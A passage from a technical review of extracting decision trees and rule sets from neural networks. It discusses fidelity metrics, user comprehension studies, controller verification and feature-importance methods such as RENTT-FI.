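*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) describes fidelity as a comparison of the extracted model with the network, in which the network's outputs count as correct even when they are mistaken. Wurm avoids the word because in the literature it often refers to agreement with the training data rather than with the network.

Accuracy and fidelity can differ widely. Suppose that inputs are spread evenly over the square where x1 and x2 both run from 0 to 3, and that the true class is positive exactly when x1 > 1.5. The example network predicts positive when x1 − x2 > 1. A tree with the single test x1 > 1.5 then predicts the true class for every input (100% accuracy) but agrees with the network on only 69.4% of inputs (69.4% fidelity). The figures are reversed for the tree that is equivalent to the network.

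With two classes, if the network has accuracy a and the tree has fidelity f, the tree's accuracy lies between a + f − 1 and 1 − |a − f|, provided a + f is at least 1. If both are 90%, the tree's accuracy can be anything from 80% to 100%, depending on whether the tree disagrees with the network where the network is right or where it is wrong.

### Comparison with a constant answer

The network puts only 22.2% of the square in the positive class. A "tree" that always answers "negative" therefore has a fidelity of 77.8%, which is higher than that of the test x1 > 1.5, although it contains no information about the inputs. Measuring agreement separately for each of the network's classes exposes the problem:

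| Model | Fidelity | Where the network is positive | Where the network is negative | Average of the two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always negative | 77.8% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| x1 > 1.5 | 69.4% | 93.8% | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| x1 > 1.67 and x2 < 1.33 | 92.6% | 77.8% | 96.8% | 87.3% |

Raw fidelity means little unless compared with the fidelity of the best constant answer. If the network gives 95% of inputs the same class, a tree can reach 95% fidelity by always predicting that class.

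The average over the classes does not account for how rare the positive class is. The test x1 > 1.5 scores 78.1% on this average, but only 41.7% of its positive answers match the network's. Someone who plans to act on those answers needs the second figure too.

### Gaps and conflicts between rules

Because several rules or none may apply to an input, rule sets need further measures:

- *Coverage* is the share of inputs to which at least one rule applies.
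- *Overlap* is the share to which two or more rules apply.
- *Conflict* is the share to which rules with different conclusions apply.

Take two rules for the example network:

IF x1 > 2 AND x2 < 2 THEN positive

IF x2 > 1 THEN negative

The two rules cover 77.8% of the same square. Both apply where x1 > 2 and x2 is between 1 and 2, and they predict different classes there, so overlap and conflict are both 11.1%. If inputs without a rule count as negative, fidelity is 88.9% whichever rule takes priority, because each matches the network on half of the conflicting inputs. The choice still changes the predicted class of one input in nine. Leaving out the inputs without a rule would raise fidelity to 92.9%, so a fidelity figure for a rule set is incomplete without its coverage and default class.

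### Measures of size

Researchers usually approximate comprehensibility by size. For a tree, they count the tests or leaves, or take the depth, which is the number of tests on the longest path. The average path length weights each leaf ℓ by the share of inputs that reach it:

average path length = Σ_ℓ P(ℓ) · depth(ℓ).

For a rule set, the corresponding measures are the number of rules and the number of conditions per rule. Three trees for the class of the example network compare as follows:

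| Tree | Fidelity | Tests | Leaves | Depth | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 > 1.67 and x2 < 1.33 | 92.6% | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.44 |
| x1 − x2 > 1 | 100% | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Exact conversion without impossible branches | 100% | 8 | 9 | 5 | 3.54 |

The last two trees classify every input identically, so a tree's size depends on how the function is written as well as on the function itself.

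### Fidelity away from the test data

A held-out test set, made of examples not used to build the tree, usually comes from the same source as the training data, so even a larger one may not reveal that fidelity drops when the inputs change. Suppose that in both sets x1 runs from 0 to 3 and x2 from 0 to 0.5. The network's boundary then lies between x1 = 1 and x1 = 1.5, and the tree's test x1 > 1.25 has a fidelity of 95.8%. If x2 later moves to between 2.5 and 3, the network always outputs "negative", but the tree still outputs "positive" whenever x1 > 1.25, and its fidelity falls to 41.7%.

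Correlated features cause a similar problem even when fidelity is perfect. If a lending model uses only an applicant's ethnicity, in a town where postcode perfectly predicts ethnicity, a rule that uses only postcode can match the model on every applicant while hiding the reason for its decisions. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) proves that an explanation with perfect fidelity can mislead in this sense, assuming that people judge a model by whether its explanation contains the features they want and leaves out the ones they object to.

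They also tested the effect on experts in law and criminal justice. Their classifier for bail decisions was a readable set of rules that used race and gender. They built an explanation that had to leave out both and favoured features such as previous jail time. The experts were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier when they saw this explanation than when they saw the actual rules. An exact rewriting would have shown race and gender, because it must match the classifier even on people whose other features don't follow the usual correlation with race and gender.

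### How many test inputs are enough?

Suppose a tree disagrees with the network on a share p of inputs. A test on n independent inputs finds no disagreement with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If n inputs reveal no disagreement, one can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most about 3/n. That is 1% for 300 inputs and 0.1% for 3,000. A single disagreement among the n inputs raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

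The limit applies to a tree chosen before looking at the test inputs. Suppose someone tests 20 trees whose true disagreement rates are all 3/n and reports the best one. If the trees' errors are independent, the chance that at least one tree shows no disagreement is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

Even a valid limit bounds only the rate of disagreement under one distribution and doesn't show where the disagreements are. On the square, 1% of the area could be a single patch 0.3 wide and 0.3 high in which every input gets the wrong class. A proof of equivalence rules out such patches both inside and outside the square. The region-by-region check is such a proof for the test x1 − x2 > 1. Wurm's hardness result implies that a proof may take too long for larger networks, and a sampling limit is then often the best guarantee available.

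### What experiments with readers have found

Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) compared decision tables, binary trees, propositional rules and oblique rules in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*. Participants classified cases, checked statements against a model and judged whether two models were equivalent. They answered significantly more accurately, quickly and confidently with decision tables than with the other formats, and found tables easiest to use. The participants were business students with no experience of any of the formats, so the ranking may differ for specialists.

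Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, studied the size and shape of trees. They asked 98 questions about trees with 3 to 11 leaves that sort animals into classes such as mammals and birds. Of 69 respondents, 52 finished the survey. They included data-mining experts, other IT specialists and students. Four of the tasks had right and wrong answers:

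| Task | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
| Find which features must change to give an animal another class | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
| Check a statement against the tree | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
| Find an unusual property within a class, such as birds that can't fly | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

Almost everyone found it easy to trace one path. The last task required readers to look across the tree, and experts answered 89% of its questions correctly, while students answered 64%. This matters because people usually extract trees to learn how the network behaves in general, which they can't learn by following a single path.

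The depth of the deepest leaf that a question required affected speed and perceived difficulty most, more than the size of the rest of the tree. When respondents rated 11 whole trees, the average difficulty rating had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves, 0.88 with the number of nodes and 0.57 with depth. Piltaver and colleagues also tried a measure that adds up the number of branches at each node on the path to a leaf and weights each leaf by its share of examples, which had a correlation of 0.94. In a binary tree this measure is twice the average path length, so the result gives some support to average path length as a measure of difficulty.

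Presentation also had a large effect. Respondents strongly preferred a drawn tree to one printed as plain text, and preferred meaningful feature names to meaningless ones. The trees were small and covered a familiar subject, and Piltaver and colleagues warn against extending the results to large trees.

#### Readers of extracted models

*Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) reports a study that tested rule-based explanations of a five-layer network that predicts depression. Each of the 33 participants saw one of three explanations and answered five questions, such as whether a 65-year-old woman was certain to be classed as healthy. Participants answered 94.5% of questions correctly with BETA, the researchers' own method, compared with 89.2% and 83.7% with the other two. If the groups were equal in size, the first two figures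 differ by only about three answers out of 55. The times differed more clearly, at 160 seconds for BETA against 231 and 369 for the others.

Another 11 people answered the same questions using explanations that BETA had arranged around the features in each question. They got 98.3% right in an average of 78 seconds. *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) reports identical figures for a method called MUSE, so the two papers should count as one experiment.

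The researchers marked the answers against the explanation's own rules, so a participant could answer correctly about the explanation and still be wrong about the network wherever the two differed. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) similarly tested how well people understood an extracted model, a 31-node tree taken from a random forest for diabetes risk. On one question about the tree, 91% of users answered correctly. To measure how well people understand the network itself, researchers would have to ask them to predict its output on new inputs and compare those predictions with its actual output.

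### The hidden cost of an oblique split

Only one of these experiments, by Huysmans and colleagues, included weighted sums, and it presented them as rules rather than trees. Its main result, that decision tables did best, does not measure how much harder a weighted sum is to read than a single threshold. The trees used by Piltaver and colleagues tested properties such as whether an animal has a backbone, so the findings about leaves and depth do not carry over to equivalent trees, whose tests are oblique.

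A node count gives a single-feature threshold and an oblique split the same weight. A person can check the threshold at a glance, but applying an oblique split to a 784-pixel image by hand takes 784 multiplications, or more than an hour per node at five seconds each.

Counting nonzero coefficients along the path is fairer than counting tests, and it can reverse a ranking. The exact test x1 − x2 > 1 is shorter than the two-test tree by number of tests, since it uses one and the tree uses 1.44 on average. But it has two coefficients, while the tree still averages 1.44, so by that count it is longer. Coefficient counts are imperfect too. A reader may understand "income minus spending" at once and not understand "0.37 times age minus 1.82 times blood pressure", though both have two coefficients. Finding out how readers weigh these factors would take an experiment with oblique trees.

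### Combining the measures in one objective

High fidelity, full coverage and small size trade off against each other. Monke and colleagues cite a list of 12 desirable properties of explanations and note that some, such as completeness and compactness, conflict. BETA and MUSE handle the conflict by giving each property a weight and searching for the rule set with the highest weighted total.

Both methods produce *two-level decision sets*. An outer condition picks out a group, such as patients over 50, and inner rules describe how the model treats that group. With the constants left out, both methods maximise

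λ4 · cover − λ5 · disagreement − λ3 · overlap − λ1 · conditions − λ2 · shared features.

*Cover* is the number of inputs to which a rule applies. *Disagreement* is the number of inputs on which a rule's conclusion differs from the model's class, summed over all rules. *Overlap* is the number of inputs that two rules share, summed over all pairs of rules, with each pair counted twice. *Conditions* is the total number of tests, and *shared features* counts features that appear in both an outer and an inner condition. The user also sets upper limits. In the 2019 experiments, these were 20 rules, seven tests in any condition and five groups.

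The two rules from the earlier example illustrate the trade-off. With 900 inputs spread evenly over the square, every weight set to 1 and nesting ignored, the rule "IF x2 > 1 THEN negative" covers 600 inputs, is wrong on 50 and has one condition, so the objective is 549. Adding "IF x1 > 2 AND x2 < 2 THEN positive" gains 100 for newly covered inputs but loses 200 for overlap, 50 for errors and 2 for conditions, which lowers the objective by 152. Narrowing the second rule to x2 ≤ 1 removes the overlap and the errors, so adding it raises the objective by 98 instead.

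Finding the best rule set is NP-hard, so both methods use a local search that guarantees about one fifth of the best possible score. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because the score includes very large constants, from which the methods subtract each penalty to keep every term positive. With equal weights, a rule set with no rules already gets more than half of the maximum score.

Lakkaraju and colleagues chose the weights using thresholds that probably matter more than the weights themselves. They started every weight at 100 and lowered the weights one at a time, as long as the rules covered at least 95% of a validation set, overlapped on at most 5% and agreed with the model on more than 85%. A user can understand and debate these thresholds, whereas a weight of 60 or 80 has no obvious meaning.

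The resulting rules were not especially short. The 2017 paper reports a fidelity of about 85% at an average of ten conditions per rule, and the 2019 paper reports about 80%. The competing methods needed at least 20 conditions to reach the same fidelity. Neither paper compares these figures with the fidelity of always giving the same answer.

### What to report about an extracted model

A single fidelity figure leaves out most of what a reader needs in order to judge an extracted model. For the two-test tree, a short but adequate report would contain the following:

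| Item | Two-test tree for the example network |
|---|---|
| Model | Positive if x1 > 1.67 and x2 < 1.33, otherwise negative |
| Inputs for the comparison | Spread evenly over the square from 0 to 3 |
| Fidelity | 92.6%, calculated from areas |
| Best constant answer | 77.8% |
| Fidelity by class | 77.8% on positive inputs, 96.8% on negative inputs |
| Coverage and conflict | 100% and 0%, as for any complete tree |
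| Size | 2 tests with one feature each, 3 leaves, average path length 1.44 |
| Example of a disagreement | (1.6, 0.1), where the network is positive and the tree negative |
| Other inputs | Fidelity of 80.1% on the square from 0 to 6 |
| Proof of equivalence | None possible, because the two differ |
| Tests with readers | None |

When fidelity is estimated from a sample, the report should also give the number of inputs and a confidence limit. If true labels exist, it should give the accuracy of both the network and the tree. For a rule set, it should state the default class and how conflicts between rules are settled. For a model with oblique splits, it should give the number of coefficients per test.

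## What has the exact form been used for?

Researchers have used the exact form mainly to verify controllers and to calculate feature importance. A proof about an equivalent tree also holds for the network, and on two simulated control tasks a solver finished proofs up to 21 times faster using the tree instead of the network. For feature importance, the exact form provides the coefficients, but researchers must still define how to calculate importance from them, and reasonable definitions can give opposite answers.

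### Why discrete actions are hard to verify

A controller repeatedly reads the state of a system, such as a car's position and speed, and chooses an action that changes the state. Verifying the controller means proving that the system behaves as required from every starting state in a given set. Simulations can't prove this, because they cover only finitely many starting states.

Many verifiers calculate a set that contains every state the system could be in after one step, then repeat the calculation from that set. The sets are usually slightly too large, and Chang and colleagues point out that controllers with discrete actions tend to amplify the error. Suppose a verifier can calculate the output y only to within 0.02. If the controller applies y as a force, the force is uncertain by at most 0.02. But if it pushes fully right when y > 0 and fully left otherwise, the verifier has to allow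 for both pushes when y = 0.01.

An exact description of the network avoids this error but creates many cases. Each hidden unit with pre-activation t needs an extra variable z and the conditions

z ≥ t, z ≥ 0, and either z = 0 or z = t.

The "either/or" doubles the number of cases, and the choice of action adds more. An equivalent tree needs no variables for hidden units. Each leaf is one case, with linear inequalities on the state and a fixed action.

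Suppose the example network controls x1, lowering it by 0.5 when the class is positive and raising it by 0.5 otherwise, while x2 stays at 0. To verify that every start with x1 between 1.2 and 1.4 leads to x1 ≤ 1 after one step, a solver searches for a counterexample in each of the nine leaves of the cleaned tree for the class. Eight leaves each require x1 ≤ x2, x1 + x2 > 2 or x1 − x2 ≤ 1, and no start in this range meets any of these conditions. In the ninth, the class is positive, so a counterexample would need x1 − 0.5 > 1, or x1 > 1.5. No start in the range satisfies this either, so the claim holds.

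The number of cases grows exponentially with the number of steps. With 16 activation patterns and two actions, the network has 32 conceivable cases per step, or about 10^15 over ten steps. The tree has 9 cases per step, or about 3.5 billion over ten steps. Good solvers rule out most cases without trying them, but the tree has already excluded the impossible patterns. A tree with the single test x1 − x2 > 1 would have only 2^10 = 1,024 cases over ten steps, so a smaller tree could help much more than the conversion alone.

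### Experiments on MountainCar and CartPole

In the 2023 version of their paper, Chang and colleagues compared networks with their equivalent trees on the two control tasks they had used to measure tree size:

| | MountainCar | CartPole |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | left, idle, right | left, right |
| Starting states | position from −0.11 to −0.1, at rest | cart position and pole angle each from −0.1 to 0, at rest |
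| Requirement | reach position 0.5 within T steps | pole within 12° of upright at step T |
| Hidden layers of networks shown | one unit; 32 and 32 units | 8 units; 8 and 8 units |
| T in the main comparison | 200 | 25 |
| Largest speed-up | 21 times | 2 times |

They wrote their own solver, which combines Z3, a tool for logical conditions, with Gurobi, a tool for optimisation. They used it in two ways.

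The first method describes all T steps at once, with one copy of the controller per step, and searches for a run that breaks the requirement. For a MountainCar network with a single hidden unit, this took more than 60,000 seconds (nearly 17 hours) once T exceeded 38, compared with 64 for the equivalent three-leaf tree. Running time still grew rapidly with the tree, and no CartPole controller could be checked within that time beyond ten steps.

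The second method covers one or two steps at a time. It encloses the reachable states in a rectangle and uses that rectangle as the next starting set. This takes far less computation, but a rectangle can include states that the system never reaches, so the method may fail to prove a true claim, though it can't prove a false one. The 21-fold and 2-fold speed-ups come from this method, and the tree's advantage grew with the number of layers in the network.

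Chang and colleagues built each tree in less than a minute. They report this time separately and do not say that the speed-ups include it. If a proof took ten minutes with the network and five with the tree, a one-minute conversion would reduce the speed-up from a factor of 2 to about 1.7. The conversion time would hardly matter for proofs that take hours, and one tree can be used for many proofs.

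The requirements were narrow. The tested MountainCar interval is only 0.01 wide and lies outside the range where runs normally start, −0.6 to −0.4. The CartPole requirement concerns only the last step, so a controller could pass even if the pole tipped too far earlier and recovered. The published formula for this requirement has its inequality reversed, although the text describes it correctly.

A more important limit is that the comparison used the same solver for the tree and the original network. The results show that the tree made this solver faster, but not that converting a network is better than giving it to a specialised network verifier. Chang and colleagues leave a fuller comparison with state-of-the-art verification tools to future work.

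Chang and colleagues found that the trees took longer to choose an action as the number of layers grew, so they propose verifying the tree but using the network as the controller. This is valid only because the tree and the network always choose the same action. A proof about a distilled tree might not hold for the original network, because a distilled tree only approximates it.

#### Larger controllers and switched systems

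*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) works directly with the networks. Its example is ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that runs one of five ReLU networks at each step. Each network takes five inputs and scores five possible manoeuvres. Standard ACAS Xu networks have 300 hidden units, so the rough count N^d/d! suggests about 300^5/120, or 20 billion, regions per network. A complete tree of that size would be impractical. The controller also converts the aircraft's position into polar coordinates before running the network, so the tree's tests would be linear in those coordinates but curved in the original ones.

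Engineers can also combine the regional formulas with a model of the system being controlled. Soto and Prabhakar (2025), in *A compositional algorithm for computing a switched system representation of neural network controllers*, translate controllers into *switched systems*, which follow different equations in different modes. For example, suppose the example network's output changes x1 to x1 − 0.1y at each step. In the region where all four units are on, substituting y = 2x1 − 2x2 − 2 gives

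new x1 = 0.8x1 + 0.2x2 + 0.2.

Where y = −2, the rule is instead new x1 = x1 + 0.2. Each activation region becomes a mode, so existing methods for switched systems can analyse the controller and the controlled system together. The modes are linear only if the controlled system is. In MountainCar, the pull of gravity depends on the cosine of a multiple of the position, so the modes are still nonlinear after the network is rewritten.

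### How RENTT-FI calculates importance

Monke and colleagues summarise their equivalent trees with a method called RENTT-FI, where FI stands for feature importance. For each input, it reports two quantities per feature:

- The *effect* is the feature's coefficient A_j in the local affine map.
- The *contribution* is A_j · x_j, the coefficient times the feature's value.

At (3, 1), the example network computes y = 2x1 − 2x2 − 2. The effects of x1 and x2 are 2 and −2, and their contributions are 6 and −2. These contributions and the constant −2, which Monke and colleagues call the *intercept*, add up to the output of 2.

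The regional contribution is the average absolute contribution over the training examples in a region. The global contribution then averages these regional values:

global_j = (1/R) Σ_r (1/n_r) Σ_(x in r) |A_j^r · x_j|,

where R is the number of regions that contain examples, n_r is the number of examples in region r, and A_j^r is the coefficient of feature j there. The method calculates the direction of each feature separately, from the sign of the same average without absolute values.

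This formula gives every region equal weight, however few examples it contains. Suppose the data consist of 99 examples at (1.5, 0.2) and one at (3, 1). The contribution of x2 has an absolute value of 0.2 in the first region and 2 in the second, so its global contribution is 1.1. Averaging over examples would give 0.22. In the constrained boots-and-bags network of Chu and colleagues, two of the three regions held only 12 of the 8,000 images, but this formula would give them two thirds of the weight.

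The calculation doesn't require a tree. A_j is the gradient of the output, so the local contribution is the same as gradient × input, an older explanation method. Regional and global values only require grouping the examples by activation pattern. The tree is a convenient place to store the results, and the exactness comes from the local affine maps.

### Tests with known answers

Monke and colleagues compared RENTT-FI with five other methods. Three of them, LIME, SHAP and BreakDown, explain individual outputs. SHAP measures how learning a feature's value changes the prediction, averaged over different sets of already known features. BreakDown fixes the features one after another and records how the average prediction changes. The other two are global methods: Shapley Effects, which divides the output's variance among the features, and SAGE, which measures how much each feature helps the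 model predict.

They first trained small networks to copy two simple functions almost perfectly. The first was y = |x|. RENTT-FI recovered the expected coefficients, −1 for negative x and 1 for positive x. SHAP and BreakDown gave the same contributions apart from a constant shift of 0.5. The shift from SHAP arises because its intercept is the average output, while RENTT-FI's is the constant in the local formula. At x = 0.3, for example, RENTT-FI has an intercept of 0 and a contribution of 0.3, while SHAP has an intercept of 0.5 and a contribution of −0.2, so both add up to 0.3. LIME's values differed more and stayed flat over long stretches.

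The second function was y = 4a + b + 0.001c. (The paper's text once gives the last coefficient as 0.01.) RENTT-FI found an effect of 4 for a and a contribution of 0.39, about 4 times the average value of a. Shapley Effects gave 0.057 for a and 0.0034 for b, and SAGE gave 0.054 and 0.0027. Monke and colleagues conclude that these two methods underestimate the features and exaggerate how much more a matters than b.

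The definition of Shapley Effects can explain its result, so the result need not be an error. If the features vary independently and equally, the variance due to each is proportional to its squared coefficient. The ratio between a and b should then be 16 to 1, and the reported ratio is about 17 to 1. SAGE, which is also based on squared errors here, gives 20 to 1. The expected answer of 4 to 1 is the ratio of the coefficients, so the test favours a method that reports coefficients.

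The abstract's claim that only RENTT matches the known answers is too strong, because Monke and colleagues themselves show that SHAP and BreakDown agree with RENTT on y = |x| once the intercept is taken into account.

### Is it the ground truth?

Monke and colleagues call their results "ground truth" explanations. The term is accurate for the coefficients, which describe the network exactly within a region, but less accurate for contributions, because they depend on what the input is compared with.

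Take the input (3, 1) again, and suppose that (3, 2) is a typical input. The network returns 0 there, and both points lie in the same region. One can ask how the terms of the formula add up to 2, or why the output is 2 and not the typical 0:

| Definition | x1 | x2 | Starting value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient times value | 6 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| Coefficient times difference from (3, 2) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

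Under the first definition, x1 matters most and x2 lowers the output. Under the second, x1 contributes nothing and x2 accounts for the whole increase, because x2 is lower than usual. Both definitions use the same exact coefficients and add up to the correct output. SHAP would give the second answer if the data averaged (3, 2) and stayed within this region, and the features were independent.

The first definition also depends on where a feature's scale starts. Recording x1 as its distance above 3 changes the formula to 2x1 − 2x2 + 4 and lowers the contribution of x1 at the same input from 6 to 0, even though a network with adjusted first-layer biases would give the same outputs. Recording a temperature in kelvin rather than Celsius has the same kind of effect. Monke and colleagues rescale every feature to run from 0 to 1, which makes the features comparable but sets the zero point at the smallest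 value in the data.

Other exact methods give different explanations. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) derives an attribution formula for the same class of piecewise linear functions. Each feature's attribution is a weighted sum of the outputs at the centres of the network's regions, so it combines information from the whole input space, whereas RENTT-FI explains an input with the coefficients of one region. Lim and colleagues obtain several explanations of a single input by choosing different paths through the network.

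Monke and colleagues acknowledge that "importance" has several meanings and that a comparison may be skewed towards the meaning one prefers. This caveat applies to their own comparison, which counts distance from RENTT-FI as error. They also note that it is often unclear whether the values from global methods represent effects or contributions.

### Results on standard data sets

On six standard data sets, the three local methods differed greatly from RENTT-FI. On a seventh, forest cover type, they needed too much memory to run. Monke and colleagues divided the typical difference between two methods by the average size of their values. Between RENTT-FI and the local methods, this relative error was at least 150% for regression and about 1,700% to 10,400% for classification. Among the local methods, it was 44% to 496% for classification.

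Part of the gap in classification probably arises because the methods explain different outputs. RENTT-FI explains the scores before the final softmax or similar function, which can be 10 or 100, while LIME, SHAP and BreakDown usually explain class probabilities, which can't exceed 1. The large percentages are therefore weak evidence that the other methods misidentify the important features.

Rankings avoid this difference in scale. The table shows agreement between the global methods' rankings, measured by Krippendorff's α, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means neither agreement nor systematic disagreement:

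| Data | Shapley Effects and SAGE | Shapley Effects and RENTT-FI | SAGE and RENTT-FI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, regression | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| California house prices | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Iris | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Diabetes, classification | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Wine quality | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Car evaluation | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Forest cover type | 0.97 | −0.41 | −0.44 |

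On four of the seven data sets, RENTT-FI ranked the features much as the other methods did. On the other three, the choice of method would change which features a reader considers important. The table can't show which ranking is more useful, because the methods measure different things.

Monke and colleagues also applied LIME, SHAP and BreakDown to both the network and its equivalent tree. The explanations should match, but on several classification sets they differed by more than 200%. They conclude that these methods depend on how a model is implemented. However, the methods use only a model's outputs, so apart from random sampling, they should produce the same explanations for two models that give the same output for every query. It is more likely that the outputs of the network and the tree differed. The altered inputs that the methods generate may have reached regions missing from the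 pruned tree, or the tree may have returned scores where the network returned probabilities.

RENTT-FI also produced local explanations in 0.02 to 0.04 seconds, roughly 300 to 500 times faster than LIME and 1,800 to 7,500 times faster than SHAP. Most of the networks had only 12 hidden units, and Monke and colleagues don't know at what size the conversion would become slower than the other methods. They did not time an ordinary gradient calculation, which would give the same local values without a tree.

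### Practical uses

In finance, the clearest example is still the home-loan study by Sudjianto and colleagues, who compared a network's coefficients in each region with what lenders expect. The comparison required only the list of local models.

The medical and engineering evidence is more preliminary. Monke and colleagues tested the exact method on two diabetes data sets, but no doctor used the explanations. On the classification set, the method ranked the features in nearly the same order as Shapley Effects, so a doctor who needed only a ranking would have gained little from it. A project on modelling drop forging, a method of shaping metal, partly funded the work, but the experiments include no forging data.

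Their trees showed that some networks used a single linear formula for all the data, which suggests that a linear model would have been enough. The trees also record how many training examples reach each region, so an engineer can see where a network has had little training data. Both checks need only the activation patterns of the training examples, not a definition of importance.

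## Does the rewriting make the network easier to understand?

Rewriting a small network with few inputs can make it easier to understand. For larger networks, the exact tree is usually harder to read than the network. A computer can still use the tree to answer some questions about individual predictions, and the answers may be short enough to read.

### How the claim changed

The first version of Aytekin's abstract, dated 11 October 2022, called neural networks "interpretable by design" and the black-box view of them obsolete. The third version, dated two weeks later, says only that the work "paves the way to tackle their black-box nature". Aytekin kept the claim that networks are equivalent to decision trees but dropped the conclusion that this makes them interpretable. The third version also notes that a first layer of 64 units would give a tree at least 2^64 branches before any pruning,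 which Aytekin calls "already intractable".

Other papers on exact trees also make mixed claims about interpretability. Nguyen and colleagues wrote in 2020 that their tree provides "an interpretable representation", but listed its exponential growth as a drawback. Monke and colleagues called their exact trees "too complex to understand", yet concluded that the conversion makes a network's decisions more understandable.

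Aytekin's original conclusion assumes that every decision tree is interpretable. But Lipton (2016) argues in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that no type of model is interpretable in itself, including linear models, rule sets and decision trees.

### Equivalence alone proves little

A network with 20 yes/no inputs is also equivalent to a lookup table with 1,048,576 rows, one for each combination of inputs. Anyone can look up a row, but the row doesn't explain the output. Such a table exists for any program with these inputs, including one that encrypts them, so being equivalent to something in a readable format isn't enough to stop a program from being a black box.

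The tree can still be useful, even though this objection refutes the original claim. One leaf covers a whole region of inputs, while a table needs a row for every input. The example network accepts infinitely many inputs, but its tree needs only eight leaves. The benefit depends on how many inputs share a leaf, which varies between networks. By contrast, the credit network of Sudjianto and colleagues had almost one region per training example.

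### Following the calculation by hand

Lipton calls a model *simulatable* if a person can work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. Lipton distinguishes the size of the whole model from the work needed for one prediction, since a tree can be huge while its paths stay short.

Most exact trees are too large overall to be simulatable. People may disagree about what size is reasonable, but Lipton argues that human limits keep this disagreement within a few orders of magnitude, and a tree with millions of leaves is too large by any reasonable standard. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses Lipton's terms and keeps its decision trees simulatable by limiting their depth. An exact conversion can't limit depth this way, because cutting off feasible branches generally changes the outputs.

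The work for one prediction is a better argument for the tree. However many leaves the tree has, each path has at most one test per hidden unit, so every decision has an exact trace. Whether the trace is shorter than the network's own calculation depends on the number of inputs. A second-layer unit takes one multiplication per first-layer unit in the network, but one per input feature in the tree. The table compares three networks of sizes that appeared in earlier experiments:

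| Inputs | Hidden layers | Outputs | Multiplications in the network | Multiplications on a full tree path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32, 32 | 1 | 1,120 | 130 |
| 784 | 8, 2 | 2 | 6,292 | 9,408 |
| 784 | 256, 128, 100 | 10 | 247,272 | 387,296 |

Aytekin expects the tree to need less computation because hidden layers are usually much wider than the input. The tree needs less only for the first network. For the other two, the original network is faster to work through by hand.

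A path can also include tests that aren't needed to guarantee its class. At (2, −1), the cleaned tree of the example network tests x1 − x2 > 0, x1 + x2 > 2 and x1 − x2 > 1, but the last test alone guarantees the positive class. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) gives algorithms that remove such tests.

### Reading a single test

Lipton's second criterion, *decomposability*, requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. A node that selects patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150 meets this criterion, but a weighted sum of 784 pixels generally doesn't. Switching to axis-aligned tests would make each node readable, but *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) warns that this can produce an intractable number of rules, because a network's boundaries are usually not parallel to the axes.

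The tree's first-layer tests are no harder to read than the network, because the network's first layer computes the same weighted sums. In later layers the tree may be clearer, because it expresses each condition in terms of the inputs. The example network's condition h2 − h1 + 1 > 0 means little to a reader who doesn't know what h1 and h2 represent. Where both first-layer units are on, this condition becomes x2 > 0.5 in the tree. If x2 were an applicant's debt ratio, a lender could judge whether that threshold made sense.

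Even a readable coefficient can mislead. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes features such as old age or immunodeficiency. An exact rewriting reproduces such a coefficient, but it can't show whether vaccination causes the difference in risk.

### What unfolding hides

A network computes each hidden unit once and reuses the result, while a tree repeats the calculation on many branches. In a network with 784 input pixels and ten first-layer units, the first unit of the second layer has ten weights and a bias. If the first layer's weight vectors are linearly independent, all 1,024 on/off patterns of that layer are possible, and the tree needs a version of the second-layer test for each. Each version has 784 pixel coefficients, for a total of 802,816. Every version combines the same ten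 weight vectors, omitting those of units that are off, but a reader of the tree sees 1,024 different lists of pixel coefficients.

The example network has the same problem on a small scale. Its tree contains the tests x1 > 1.5, x1 − x2 > 1 and x1 + x2 > 3 on different branches, but nothing in the tree shows that all three are the same condition, h1 + h2 > 1. The one-test classifier is also easier to find from the intermediate value h1 than from the tree's leaves.

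A network can also be much smaller than an equivalent tree. Kumano and Akutsu prove that a three-layer network can reproduce any axis-aligned tree or random forest with n nodes using a number of units proportional to n. Converting a network into a tree can take exponentially many nodes, as it does for the maximum of n numbers. They also show that replacing a forest of n very small trees with a single axis-aligned tree can take on the order of 2^n/√n nodes. One example is a majority vote among n yes/no features, which an oblique tree can compute with a single test.

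Merging branches into a decision diagram restores some of the sharing, but two nodes can be merged only if everything below them is identical. The 1,024 versions of the test differ, so they stay separate. Labelling each test with its hidden unit would preserve the connection between them, but the reader would then need to study the network alongside the tree.

### Regions or reusable features

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the computations inside networks, mostly look for reusable parts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a *feature* as any representation in a model that corresponds to a concept people can interpret. This differs from an input feature. An interpretable feature is sometimes a direction in the space of a layer's outputs, meaning a particular combination of units.

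The review moves away from single units because many are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond strongly to two or more distinct concepts and influence the model's behaviour for each. Such units also make equivalent trees harder to interpret, because each test checks whether one unit is on. If a unit responds to both cats and cars, the test gives its state exactly but doesn't show which of the two the network has detected.

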